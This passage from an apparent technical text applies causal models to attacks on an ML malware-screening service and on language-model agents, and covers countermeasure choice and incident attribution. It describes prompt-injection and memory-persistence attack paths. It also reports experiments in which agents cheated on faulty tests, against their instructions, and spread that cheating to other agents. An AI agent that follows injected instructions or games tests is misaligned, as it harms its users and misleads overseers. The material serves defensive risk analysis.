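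The attacker in this table wants to do as much harm as possible, but many attackers would be satisfied with getting one file past the screener. With limits in place, such an attacker would stay with evasion, because its chance of success is 0.20, compared with 0.152 for poisoning. The expected loss would then be 0.066 with or without the patch.

The smart-grid method also accounts for the attacker's effort by dividing probability times harm by the cost of the attack, so the attacker would stay with evasion if poisoning cost more than about 1.5 times as much. Poisoning may well cost that much, as it requires a break-in and substitute data. The method assumes that a defence doesn't change the attacker's costs, but query limits raise them, because opening more accounts to get around the limits takes time and money.

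The company can choose countermeasures without settling all this. With a budget of 3, limits are the best choice under each of these assumptions about the attacker. With a budget of 4, no other set does better than limits and a fix. The assumptions matter more for a company that can afford only the patch, which might prevent a good deal of harm or none at all.

### Causal models with decision-makers

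In an ordinary causal model, the attacker's behaviour has to follow a fixed rule, such as "always try evasion". An influence diagram leaves that choice open. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, divide the variables of such a model into three groups:

- State variables describe the system, and each has a rule, as in any causal model.
- Decision variables have no fixed rule, because an agent chooses their values within given constraints.
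- Utility variables measure how good the outcome is for the agent.

Koller and Milch extended influence diagrams to several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities. Hammond and colleagues later developed this work into structural causal games, which combine game theory with structural causal models.

In a causal game for the example system, the company chooses a set of countermeasures within its budget, and the attacker chooses between evasion and poisoning. The state variables are those of the attack graph, such as whether the attacker controls the web server and whether the model is corrupted. The company's utility is the negative of the harm. The attacker's utility might be the harm itself, or it might be 1 if a malicious file gets through, minus the effort.

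If the attacker can see the defences before choosing a path, the analyst solves the game backwards. For each affordable set of defences, she works out which path the attacker would take, then picks the set with the lowest resulting loss. Benthall and Lujan solve a simple two-period problem of saving and spending in the same way. The consumer spends whatever is left in the second period, so the analyst solves that period first and uses the result to choose how much to spend in the first.

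An arrow into a decision variable shows what the agent knows when choosing. This matters because a secret countermeasure can have a different effect from an announced one. If the harm-seeking attacker doesn't know about the query limits, they still choose evasion and succeed only 20% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.066. If they do know, they choose poisoning, and the expected loss is 0.100. Secrecy probably won't help for long, since an attacker who keeps hitting the limits will soon notice them.

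The game also deals with one threat to modularity, which is that the attacker's behaviour changes when the company installs limits. If the analyst has modelled that behaviour as a fixed rule, the prediction fails. In a game, the attacker's aims stay the same and the analyst works out the new behaviour from them. But the analyst has to know those aims, and in the example the loss after limits is 0.100 or 0.066 depending on them. Software for such problems is still developing. Benthall and Lujan's framework handles a single agent, and they leave games with several agents to future work.

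### When robust training pays

The four options don't include training the model to resist attacks, the standard remedy in adversarial ML research. This training, for example on adversarial examples, usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Raff, Benaroch and Farris report in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025) that it can also take from 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. They argue that most companies have no immediate need for it, because attacks are unlikely or a remedy outside machine learning works better.

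Their cost model uses five quantities. The ordinary model has accuracy A, and the robust one has accuracy A − z. A share p of all inputs are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. Every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as other inputs. The expected cost per prediction is then

ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

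robust model: [cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp] × (1 − A + z)

Leaving aside the cost of training, the two are equal when

z = cₐpA / [cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp]

If both kinds of error cost the same, this reduces to z = pA. When a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, the robust version is worthwhile only if its accuracy is above 94.05%. Raff and colleagues reach the same figure, although their printed Equation 2 is missing a factor of z.

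They acknowledge that equal costs are unrealistic for many uses. In their example, an ordinary borrower who shouldn't have got a loan may still repay some of it, whereas a fraudster may have moved the money abroad.

As an illustration, suppose that the file screener's model is 99% accurate, that one file in 10,000 is an attack, and that a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error. The break-even formula assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. If only a share s succeeds, the numerator has A − (1 − s) in place of A.

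| Success of evasion against the ordinary model | Largest loss of accuracy worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 100%, as Raff and colleagues assume | 0.98 percentage points |
| 61%, as in the example system | 0.59 percentage points |
| 20%, with query limits | 0.19 percentage points |

Query limits and robust training are therefore substitutes. With limits in place, robust training is worthwhile only if it has almost no side effects, which supports the paper's argument. But if a successful attack costs 1,000 times as much as an ordinary error, the acceptable loss with limits rises to 1.7 percentage points. That ratio is plausible when the ordinary error is a false alarm and the attack is ransomware.

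The company can estimate the share of attacks by having experts check a random sample of verdicts, which Raff and colleagues recommend in any case. If the experts check 3,000 files and find no attacks, the share is probably below 0.1%. To show that it is below 0.01%, they would need to check about 30,000 files and again find none. Both estimates depend on the experts being able to recognise an attack.

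Raff and colleagues also sort attacks by how realistic they are for an average company. They rate evasion as realistic if the attacker doesn't have full knowledge of the model, and poisoning as unrealistic "absent negligence". They base these ratings mainly on their judgement. Their eight case studies contain no poisoning attack on a deployed model, but they excluded incidents in which the attackers used no machine learning, such as the corruption of Microsoft's Tay. A company's losses don't depend on whether people or an algorithm prepared the poisoned data. The example system also retrains constantly, like the systems in the real poisoning incidents that NIST lists.

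Even so, their advice suits the poisoning path. Leaving two known flaws in a row unpatched looks a lot like negligence, and repairing one of them costs less than any change to the model. They also suggest attaching a cryptographic signature to each training example and its label. The training server would then reject any pair that an intruder had altered, unless the intruder also had the signing key. Signing pairs individually wouldn't reveal deleted or duplicated examples, though, or stop an attacker who uploads poisoned files before the company signs them.

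The choice of countermeasure against evasion depends on where the model runs. In one of the case studies, researchers analysed an antivirus product from Cylance, found text that its detector associated with harmless programs, and added that text to malware, which the product then judged benign. Raff and colleagues consider robust ML one of the few workable remedies in this case, because anyone could get a copy of the product and study it. The example system keeps its model on the company's servers, where query limits can work. If the company put the model into software on its customers' computers, attackers could test as many files as they liked on their own copy, and the argument against robust training would no longer hold.

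Query limits may also achieve less than the assumed fall from 0.61 to 0.20. Raff and colleagues point out that malware authors can often evade antivirus software by "packing", which means using widely available tools to disguise a file's contents. A packed file that gets through on the first attempt needs only one query, so a query limit would not stop it.

### Side costs and automatic responses

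A company that only compares sets within a fixed budget never asks whether a purchase is worth its price. To find out, it has to express everything in the same units and include the damage that the countermeasures themselves do:

net benefit(S) = reduction in expected loss − price − side costs

Suppose a harm of 1 corresponds to $1 million, a unit of cost to $20,000, and one harm-seeking attacker arrives each year. Limits then prevent $101,000 in expected losses and cost $60,000. If they also drive away business worth more than $41,000, the company is better off without them. The patch alone saves nothing against this attacker, but once limits are in place, it prevents another $34,000 in expected losses and costs $20,000.

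The side effects of screening training data are harder to see. Screening software looks for unusual examples, and the first examples of a new malware family are unusual too. If the software rejects them, the model will take longer to learn to recognise that family. The overall accuracy may hardly change, so the company should measure accuracy on recent malware separately.

Changing the retraining schedule affects the two paths in opposite ways. Raff and colleagues recommend regular retraining against evasion, because an attack prepared for one version of the model may fail on the next. In the example system, hourly retraining also trains the model on poisoned data. Retraining less often would give the company more time to find altered data, but also give an attacker more time to use a successful evasion.

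Some fixes are impossible because the business depends on what the attacker would exploit. Ngo's software therefore asks an administrator before it removes a permission, and tries to cut off the most privileged accounts with as few questions as possible. In the example system, the software might propose closing the web server's connection to the feature store. If the website needs that connection, the administrator would refuse, and the software would look for another way to break the attack path.

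Side effects are especially important when software responds to attacks by itself, since it may disconnect a healthy machine after a false alarm. To reduce this danger, the autonomous defence system by Zhang and colleagues combines its learned causal graph with a predefined list of investigation stages to produce a map of permitted steps. For example, after an alert, the software has to collect evidence before it can declare the threat dealt with.

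Two trained policies then choose among the permitted steps. The "Blue Team" policy tries to stop threats quickly. The "Red Team" policy, which doesn't attack anything despite its name, opposes disruptive actions that lack enough evidence. If the two disagree strongly, the system passes the decision to a person. In the example system, similar rules could require the software to compare the training data with a trusted copy before replacing the current model with an older one.

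To test the parts of their system, Zhang and colleagues removed them one at a time:

| Version | False-positive rate | Share of attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1.8% | 96.1% |
| Without the causal model | 59.4% | 95.9% |
| Without the Red Team | 21.2% | 96.3% |
| Without the Blue Team | 25.1% | 97.2% |

The causal model made by far the largest difference. But without it, the system produced many more false alarms than the worst of the three earlier systems, which had a false-alarm rate of 11.2%. The result therefore shows that this design depends on its causal model, and gives little reason to expect that adding one to another design would help as much. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test a causal model with deliberately wrong arrows, which would have shown how much of the benefit comes from correct causal knowledge and how much from simply restricting the software.

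All the results come from a single laboratory dataset, and the published rates imply that roughly 86% of its test cases were attacks. Attacks are far rarer in a real network. If one case in 1,000 were an attack and the error rates stayed the same, about 95% of the system's alarms would be false. An attacker who could corrupt the monitoring records might influence the causal model, and therefore the steps the defence is allowed to take.

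## Systems that retrain, keep memory and act through tools

The risks of 0.201 for evasion and 0.100 for poisoning cover one attempt on each path through the example system, followed by one training run. But the service retrains every hour, so an intruder who fails can try again an hour later. A further complication is that systems built around language models can store what they read and act on it days later.

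### Removing the loop

The outside factors in a causal model determine the value of every variable only if the arrows form no loop, and retraining can easily create one. Suppose, as another addition to the example system, that the company labels some uploaded files with the model's own verdicts and trains on them. The model then depends on training data that depend on the model.

Let D be 1 if the feature store holds poisoned data and M be 1 if the model in service is corrupted. Training corrupts the model exactly when the data is poisoned, so M = D. If only a corrupted model's verdicts poison new data, then D = M as well. Both variables can then be 0 or both can be 1, and the equations don't determine which. Other loops have no solution. If the company restores the store whenever the model is corrupted, and the attacker poisons it again whenever the model is clean, then M = D and D = 1 −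 M, which no pair of values satisfies.

The remedy is to copy each variable for every hour t:

Mₜ = Dₜ

Dₜ₊₁ = 1 − Mₜ

A store that starts clean is now poisoned in the second hour, clean again in the third and so on, roughly as it would be in such a contest. Every loop has become a chain that runs forward in time. *Physics-constrained differentiable causal discovery of constitutive mechanisms through boundary value problems* (2026), a paper on modelling materials, states the general rule that feedback is allowed as long as every loop passes through at least one time lag. Arrows within a single hour still must not form a loop, or the analyst may have no order in which to work out the values.

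The time-indexed copies also avoid MulVAL's assumption that an attacker never loses what they have gained. "The model is corrupted at 3 pm" can stay true forever without implying that the model is still corrupted at 5 pm. Some time-indexed attack graphs still keep the assumption. In *Resilient Multi-Agent Target Localization and Tracking via BAG-Aware Mutual Information Maximization* (2026), the chance that an attacker compromises a sensor depends on which sensors were compromised one step earlier, but a compromised sensor stays compromised for the rest of the mission. That may suit a short tracking mission, though it is too pessimistic for a feature store that engineers can restore from a backup.

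Restoring the store may not be enough, though, if the model labels its own training data. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses this loop without an attacker. In his simplest case, each new model is a weighted sum of a stable signal f*, which doesn't depend on the model, and the previous model:

fₜ₊₁ = αf* + βfₜ

If β is between −1 and 1, each round multiplies the starting point's influence by β. Suppose the starting point is a corrupted model and the company has just removed all the attacker's data. If half of the training labels are the model's own scores, β is 0.5, and less than 1% of the distortion remains after seven rounds. If 95% of the labels are its own scores, 29% remains after 24 hourly rounds. Hardt's formula is for numerical predictions, such as how long people will watch a video, so it fits a malware score better than a yes-or-no verdict.

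### Twenty-four attempts a day

Bitton and colleagues' figure of 0.35 for poisoning is the chance that one attempt works. An attacker who keeps write access to the feature store gets a new attempt with every training run. If the attempts were independent, and each succeeded with probability q, the probability of at least one success in n rounds would be

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.35 and 24 rounds, the attacker succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.65²⁴, or 99.997%. In the illustrative figures used for the company's budget, screening the training data cuts q to 0.10, but the attacker's probability of success over 24 rounds is still 92%.

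The attacker must first gain write access, which has a probability of 0.433, and the harm is 0.66. The expected loss over a day from the path without screening is therefore 0.433 × 0.99997 × 0.66 = 0.286, nearly three times the expected loss from one attempt.

| Hours of write access | Success without screening | Success with screening | Loss without screening | Loss with screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
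| 1 | 35% | 10% | 0.100 | 0.029 |
| 3 | 73% | 27% | 0.207 | 0.077 |
| 8 | 97% | 57% | 0.277 | 0.163 |
| 24 | almost 100% | 92% | 0.286 | 0.263 |

Screening removes 71% of the loss from one attempt but only 8% of the loss from a day of attempts. It mostly delays a successful attack, raising the average wait from about 3 hours to 10. That delay is worth a lot if the company usually finds intruders within three hours, but very little if it takes a day. Screening and fast detection are therefore complements, which the single-attempt figures could not show.

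Real attempts are not independent, so a calculation that assumes they are can err in either direction. Successive training runs use the same algorithm on nearly the same data, so if poison failed at noon because the attacker's substitute data were unsuitable, it will probably fail at one o'clock too. At the extreme, 35% of attackers succeed in the first round and the rest never do, so the figure is still 35% after a day. Ordinary differences in skill matter much less. If half of all attackers succeed 60% of the time and the other half 10%, about 96% of them will have succeeded after 24 rounds. The daily figure depends mostly on the share of attackers who can't succeed at all. If that share is 30%, and the others succeed in half of their attempts, the average for one round is still 0.35, but the daily figure levels off at 70% and the loss at 0.200.

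An attacker with query access can test each new model and improve the poisoned examples, which may also pile up in the store. But each attempt gives the company another chance to notice the attack.

The risks of poisoning (0.286) and evasion (0.201) can be ranked only if both figures cover the same period. An attacker can repeat evasion too, and three independent tries raise its risk to 0.310. A yearly figure also depends on how often such an attacker appears. If one appears once every ten years, 0.286 becomes 0.029. The calculation still counts the harm only once, no matter how many hours the corrupted model stays in service.

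### Agents that read, remember and act

A language model is a model trained to continue text. A language-model agent is a program that lets such a model choose actions and carry them out through tools, for example searching a database or sending an email. The model reads a task, picks an action, reads the result and picks the next action. *AttriGuard* (2026) writes the context before step t as

Hₜ = (task, actions 1 to t − 1, observations 1 to t − 1)

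and has the model draw its next action from a distribution that depends on Hₜ. Each observation can therefore affect every later action. *When Prediction Shapes the Future* (2026), which deals with forecasts that change what they predict, notes that agents make this feedback persistent because they carry out actions and store the results in memory.

The observations include text written by strangers. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into such text, and the model follows them as if they came from its user.

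Suppose the file-screening company gives an agent the job of answering complaints about blocked files (this agent and its figures are illustrative). The causal graph needs five new kinds of node:

- **Outside text:** the customer's message, which anyone can write.
- **Retrieved documents:** past cases and manuals that the agent looks up.
- **Memory:** notes that the agent keeps from one case to the next.
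- **Tool calls:** the commands the agent issues, including one that releases a file from quarantine.
- **Permissions:** what the company's systems let the agent do.

With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the rules for case t might be

instruction in contextₜ = max(messageₜ, documentₜ, memoryₜ)

memoryₜ₊₁ = max(memoryₜ, instruction in contextₜ × note takenₜ)

wrongful releaseₜ = instruction in contextₜ × followedₜ × permission × (1 − blockedₜ)

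Because of the second rule, deleting the attacker's message doesn't end the attack once the agent has saved the instruction in memory. The attack can then be attempted again in each new case, much as it can with each hourly retraining. If the agent follows the stored instruction in 2% of cases and handles 50 cases a day, the chance of at least one wrongful release is 64% a day, again treating the cases as independent. Wiping the memory is an intervention that sets the memory variable to 0, but the instruction returns if the document it came from is still in the collection.

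### The causal threat graph

In *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) draw a graph of this kind for agents in general. Its nodes are stages of the agent's work or states of the system, and an arrow means that compromising one node lets the attacker compromise the next. Each arrow is labelled with the attacker's technique and any condition that technique needs. One path runs from a web page the attacker controls, through a harmful command from the model, to a changed system file. They also mark the arrows that a defence could cut.

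They describe five typical paths:

| Path | Condition | Consequence | Where a defence can cut it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | The attacker can write to the agent | A harmful tool call | A check before the tool runs |
| Outside content | The agent reads text the attacker controls | A tool call the user never asked for | Between the text and the model, or before the tool runs |
| Tool to tool | One tool can prepare the ground for another | Harm from steps that each look harmless | Narrow permissions for each tool |
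| Poisoned documents | The attacker can add to the document collection | A wrong or leaking answer to a later query | Checks on sources before the system stores them |
| Agent to agent | Agents accept each other's messages | Harmful instructions spread | Authentication of messages |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. In the rules for the complaints agent, this means setting "followed" to 1, so the company has to cut an arrow either before the text reaches the model or after the model issues its command. A check just before the tool runs is attractive because several paths pass through that point. In their survey, they also found better evidence for attacks through tools and retrieved documents than for defences against attacks that spread between agents.

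The last row of the table needs a qualification because authentication stops forged messages but not authentic ones from an agent under an attacker's influence. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) therefore uses two kinds of link between agents. An attacker uses a technical link, such as a shared password or tool, to gain access to the next agent. With the other kind, a compromised agent sends a request, which the next agent carries out with its own legitimate permissions. Changing passwords closes only the first kind of link.

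Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose measuring safety by the number of arrows on the shortest path from an untrusted input to a privileged action, where more arrows are supposed to mean more barriers. The measure is easy to compute but can mislead. An attacker has a 1% chance of getting through two steps that each succeed 10% of the time, and a 66% chance of getting through four steps that each succeed 90% of the time, so the longer path is far more dangerous. A company could also improve its score by adding a check that never blocks anything.

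Their graph has no loops and stays fixed for each deployment, so an analyst must copy it for successive cases to show an instruction that enters memory on Monday and takes effect on Friday. The MulVAL extension by Gandhi and colleagues already records some of the information needed for these copies. Its facts distinguish between agent links that use temporary memory, those that use memory lasting across runs, and those that pass one agent's output directly to the next.

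### When agents fail together

A company might add a second agent to check the first and multiply their failure rates to estimate how often both fail. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested this calculation in a preregistered experiment. The experiment ran pairs of small models on 6,000 retail and finance tasks per type of pair and used ordinary code to score the answers.

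| Second agent | First agent fails | Second agent fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% |
| Different model, same company | 39.3% | 50.8% | 19.9% | 38.2% |
| Different company's model | 37.9% | 36.9% | 14.0% | 33.1% |

If the second agent in the first row were a reviewer, it would cut undetected failures from 39.4% to 36.3%, rather than to the 14.6% given by the multiplication. Using a different model weakened the association significantly, but it remained very strong. Switching to another company's model brought no consistent further improvement. The first agent in these pairs handed its work to the second, so errors could pass between them, but agents that never saw each other's work also failed together. Hard tasks are a plausible common cause. The failures were ordinary mistakes, so the figures don't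 measure how often two agents would fall for the same attack.

Reliability engineers model shared causes of failure by splitting each component's failure rate into a part due to causes that affect every component at once and a part specific to that component. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies this to AI reviewers. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, reviewers running the same model provide no more evidence than two independent reviewers would, however many are added.

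*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) includes such a common part in a Bayesian network of agent failures. In the paper's test, three different models read chemical hazard statements from web pages, and a majority vote decided the answer. The vote failed slightly less often than it would have if the models' errors were independent, though the test covered only nine substances. Agent failures are therefore not always positively dependent, and an analyst should measure the dependence where possible. The network also includes the possibility that the voting step fails, which extra agents can't fix. Extra copies of the last agent also can't correct an error that they all receive from an earlier agent.

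Agents can fail together because their failures have a common cause or because one agent's behaviour changes the next agent's. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. They could report the fault or, against their instructions, cheat by writing code to pass that test.

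In one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted a cheater in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This difference alone doesn't prove that cheating spreads, because Vaid did not randomly assign which agents had cheating neighbours, and neighbours may share other influences. Cheating also depended on the problem, since none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second one.

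Other experiments provide the causal evidence, because Vaid chose what the agents saw. One accepted cheat in the shared record raised cheating by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 9% to 86%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

These figures show how wrong a calculation can be if it assumes independence. Suppose one GPT-4.1 agent works first and a second sees its accepted work. The first cheats with probability 0.09. The second cheats with probability 0.86 if the first did and 0.09 otherwise, so its overall probability of cheating is 0.159, compared with 0.09 under independence.

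| | Treated as independent | With the arrow between them |
|---|---|---|
| Both cheat | 1.4% | 7.7% |
| At least one cheats | 23.5% | 17.2% |

The analyst represents influence between agents by adding an arrow from one agent's output to the next agent's context. Ignoring this arrow makes the estimate too low where an attack needs both agents to fail, and too high where one failure is enough. Ignoring attacker skill caused the same two errors on the paths of the example system. The company can weaken the effect of a common cause by using different models, but to reduce influence between agents it has to change what they see.

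Rejecting bad work did not reliably stop it from influencing later agents. In another of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. So for this behaviour, starting a new conversation removed most of the influence, even though the new agent had the notes.

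### Where the probabilities come from

Few measured probabilities are available yet for the arrows in an agent attack graph. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) builds attack trees for a whole language-model system but takes the likelihoods from exploitability scores, which have the same weakness here as for the Apache flaw. The database that Gandhi and colleagues started records success rates for particular attacks on particular versions of a model. An analyst could assign such a rate to an arrow, but it may no longer be accurate after the model's next update.

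*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) sorted 36 prompt-injection attacks by the stages they reached. Of the 21 from 2025 and 2026, 12 (57%) persisted for later use and 8 spread to other systems, which is a good reason to include memory and links between agents in the graph. The 57% is not a new attack's probability of persisting, because nobody counted the attempts that failed early.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026), which studies accidental errors, comes closest to measuring the strength of an arrow in a causal graph. It follows a single false statement through a group of agents and estimates the probability that one agent's output leads another to adopt it. The fitted curves can be compared with how far the statement actually spread. But the formula combines the influences on an agent as if they were independent, and an attacker would choose a falsehood more persuasive than a typical accidental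 error.

Even without good numbers, breaking a probability into factors shows what each countermeasure could change. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) multiplies five factors to estimate how many further agents one compromised agent will compromise:

contacts per hour × hours active × chance of delivery × chance of success × chance of persisting

With illustrative values of 2, 10, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, the result is 1.2. The compromise tends to spread when the result is above 1 and to die out when it is below 1. Halving the hours active through faster detection would lower the result to 0.6. According to the paper, shared passwords and shared underlying services break the independence this calculation needs.

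An analyst who can't justify assuming that agents fail independently can report a range instead. If two agents fail 39.4% and 37.2% of the time, both fail together between 0% and 37.2% of the time, however their failures are related. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured 36.3%, close to the top of that range, so the worst case was a better estimate than independence. Testing agents together narrows the range. For four copies of one model on 717 tasks, results for single agents and pairs gave a lower bound of 24.6%, at 95% confidence, on how often all four would succeed. Adding results for groups of three raised the bound to 41.2%, compared with an observed rate of 53.3%.

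## Finding the cause of an incident

Suppose the example system judges a file "benign", but the file turns out to be ransomware and locks a customer's computers. The company now wants to know the actual cause of this error rather than its probability. The actual cause is the event or events that brought about this verdict on this file, not a general tendency such as "poisoning corrupts models".

The investigators find that an intruder had poisoned the feature store, which corrupted the model that judged the file. They also find that someone had altered the file in a way that would have fooled a clean model. Let M be 1 if the model was corrupted, E be 1 if the file was altered for evasion, and V be 1 if the file got the verdict "benign". In this incident, all three variables are 1.

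### Where "but for" fails

Courts usually test for causation by asking whether the harm would have happened without the suspected cause. In a causal model, this means changing only the variable for that cause and checking whether the outcome disappears.

The company can carry out the test on copies of its system if it has an unaltered version of the file and an older, clean model:

| | Clean model | Corrupted model |
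|---|---|---|
| Original file | malicious | benign |
| Altered file | benign | benign (the incident) |

These results fit the rule V = max(E, M). The corrupted model would have passed the file even without the alteration, and a clean model would have passed the altered file. So neither attack passes the "but for" test, yet it would be absurd to conclude that neither contributed to the verdict.

Other replay results lead to other answers. The next table assumes that a clean model catches the original file.

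| Original file, corrupted model | Altered file, clean model | What passes the "but for" test |
|---|---|---|
| malicious | malicious | Both attacks |
| malicious | benign | The alteration only |
| benign | malicious | The poisoning only |
| benign | benign | Neither |

The first row describes a backdoor whose trigger has no effect on a clean model, so the attacker needs both the trigger and the poisoning. In the second row, the trigger would have fooled even a clean model. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) uses the same modification for evasion and poisoning, so an investigator who finds such a modification in a file can't tell from it alone which attack took place.

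If a clean model passes the original file too, the service simply made a mistake, and neither attack is a cause.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. In this version, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ under three conditions:

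1. Both X = x and φ actually happened.
2. There is some set of other variables, W, such that if the investigator holds W at its actual values and changes X, φ no longer happens.
3. X contains nothing superfluous.

Let K be the causal model, u the actual values of the outside factors and w the actual values of W. The symbol ⊨ means "makes true", ¬ means "not", and square brackets contain an intervention. The conditions are then

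AC1: (K, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ

AC2: (K, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ, for some W and some x′

AC3: no proper subset of X satisfies AC1 and AC2

X may be one variable or several. If X is a single variable and W is empty, AC2 is the "but for" test, so anything that passes that test is an actual cause. AC3 prevents an investigator from adding irrelevant events to the cause, such as the attacker's choice of file name.

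In the incident, changing either E or M alone leaves V at 1, even if the investigator holds the other variable at its actual value. Changing both to 0 makes V equal to 0. The evasion and the poisoning together are therefore the cause, and each is part of it.

Halpern's example is a forest fire that a lightning strike and an arsonist's match could each have started alone. Under the two earlier definitions, each is a cause by itself, because an investigator testing the lightning may imagine that nobody dropped the match. The 2015 definition allows variables outside X to be held only at their actual values, so it can distinguish this fire from one that needed both the lightning and the match. It can distinguish the double attack from the backdoor in the same way.

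Some investigators also want to know how much each party contributed. *Audita*, a system for auditing incidents among AI agents and robots (Du and Chen, 2026), grades a cause by 1 / (number of variables in X + number in W). The evasion and the poisoning get ½ each, and each half of the backdoor attack gets 1. The grades need not add up to 1, so an insurer shouldn't treat them as shares of the bill.

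### When one attack gets there first

Now suppose the company uses two models. A quick model classifies every file first, and the service immediately releases any file labeled "benign". A slower model examines the rest, and its classification is final. The intruder corrupted the quick model, and the alteration would have fooled only the slow one.

The four replays give the same results as before, but this time the slow model never saw the file. To represent that, the investigator adds a variable B, equal to 1 if the evasion took effect:

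B = E × (1 − M)

V = max(M, B)

In the incident, E, M and V were 1 and B was 0. If the investigator sets M to 0 and lets the other variables change as a result, B becomes 1 and the file still passes, so the poisoning fails the "but for" test. But AC2 also lets the investigator hold B at its actual value of 0. Setting M to 0 then makes V 0, so the poisoning is a cause. The evasion is not a cause, because the file passes whenever M is 1, whatever the attacker did to it. The poisoning and the evasion together fail AC3 because the poisoning is enough by itself, so the poisoning is the only cause.

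Philosophers illustrate this pattern with two children who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's throw is the cause, even though the bottle would have broken without it.

Cleaning only the quick model would not have been enough, because the slow model would then have passed the same file. The company still has to predict what each countermeasure would change before it chooses a repair.

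An attack graph made only of AND and OR nodes can't represent this incident, because the rule for B contains a "not". In *Actual causality in fault trees*, Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026) study AND/OR graphs, which engineers use to trace how failures combine. They prove that for these graphs, the 2015 definition reduces to a simple search through the basic events that occurred for the smallest sets whose removal would have prevented the outcome.

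When both published attack paths are completed, that search gives nine causes. Query access and task knowledge are each a cause on their own, because both paths need them. Each of the other seven causes combines the model's weakness to evasion with one of the seven remaining conditions of the poisoning path, such as the Apache flaw. The list is correct, but it doesn't distinguish an unpatched server from the unavoidable fact that a screening service accepts files.

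### How the choice of variables changes the verdict

The variable B changed the verdict from "both together" to "poisoning alone". An investigator could get the opposite result in the original one-model incident by adding

N = M × (1 − E)

V = max(E, N)

N stands for "the model was corrupted and the file was not altered". Adding N does not change the value of V for any combination of E and M. But if the investigator holds N at its actual value of 0, setting E to 0 makes V equal to 0, and evasion becomes the only cause. Including N in the report would therefore favor a data supplier whose carelessness let in the poison.

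Halpern considers this sensitivity a feature, because analysts use the variables to express which differences matter to them. In a dispute about money, a party could also abuse it. A sensible safeguard is to require that each added variable stand for a separate event that a log could confirm. B meets this requirement, since a log could show whether the service ran the slow model. N doesn't, because a single model produces one verdict, with no separate event in which the poisoning "would have" acted.

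Caltais and colleagues showed that the 2015 definition still identifies the same basic events if an analyst only regroups AND and OR conditions under new intermediate nodes. Under the 2001 definition, even that regrouping can change which events are identified.

What counts as the cause also depends on the level of description. If one attacker carried out both attacks, and would have done neither without first deciding to target the company, that decision passes the "but for" test. This answer would satisfy the police, but the engineers would still need to know about E and M.

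### What caused the altered store to matter?

The investigators next ask how the poisoned data got into the model. In the three-variable causal model, M = A × R, where A is the altered feature store and R is automatic retraining. Both pass the "but for" test, although altering the feature store was a crime and automatic retraining was a normal setting.

One response is to consider what is normal. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, argues that the equations alone can't always determine what counts as a cause, and adds a theory of defaults. In a later version by Halpern and Hitchcock, the investigator ignores alternatives less normal than what actually happened. Retraining is normally on, so the investigator ignores the alternative with retraining off. An unaltered store is more normal than an altered one, so the alteration still counts as a cause.

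In *Security Properties as Nested Causal Statements*, Soloviev and Halpern (2021) keep both causes and ask how they are related. They argue that many security properties concern what caused one thing to be a cause of another, as in "X caused Y to be a cause of Z".

Soloviev and Halpern compare two lamps, each with two switches. The first lamp is on only if both its switches are on. The second is on if its switches are in the same position. All the switches are on, so both lamps are on. Flipping any one switch would turn its lamp off, so each switch is a cause of its lamp being on. They prove that no ordinary causal statement can distinguish the lamps, as long as no variable appears in both the cause and the effect.

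A nested statement can. If someone turns off switch 1 of the first lamp, switch 2 no longer makes any difference. Switch 1 is therefore a cause of switch 2's influence on the lamp. With the second lamp, switch 2 keeps its influence, because moving it to "off" as well turns the light back on. If X ⇝ Y means that the value of X, whatever it is, causes the value of Y, the statement

switch 1 ⇝ (switch 2 ⇝ lamp)

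is true of the first lamp and false of the second. The words "whatever it is" are essential. If the inner statement were only about the lamp being *on*, turning off switch 1 would make it false for both lamps, and the difference would disappear.

The rule M = A × R works like the first lamp. With retraining off, the contents of the store have no effect on the model, so

R ⇝ (A ⇝ M)

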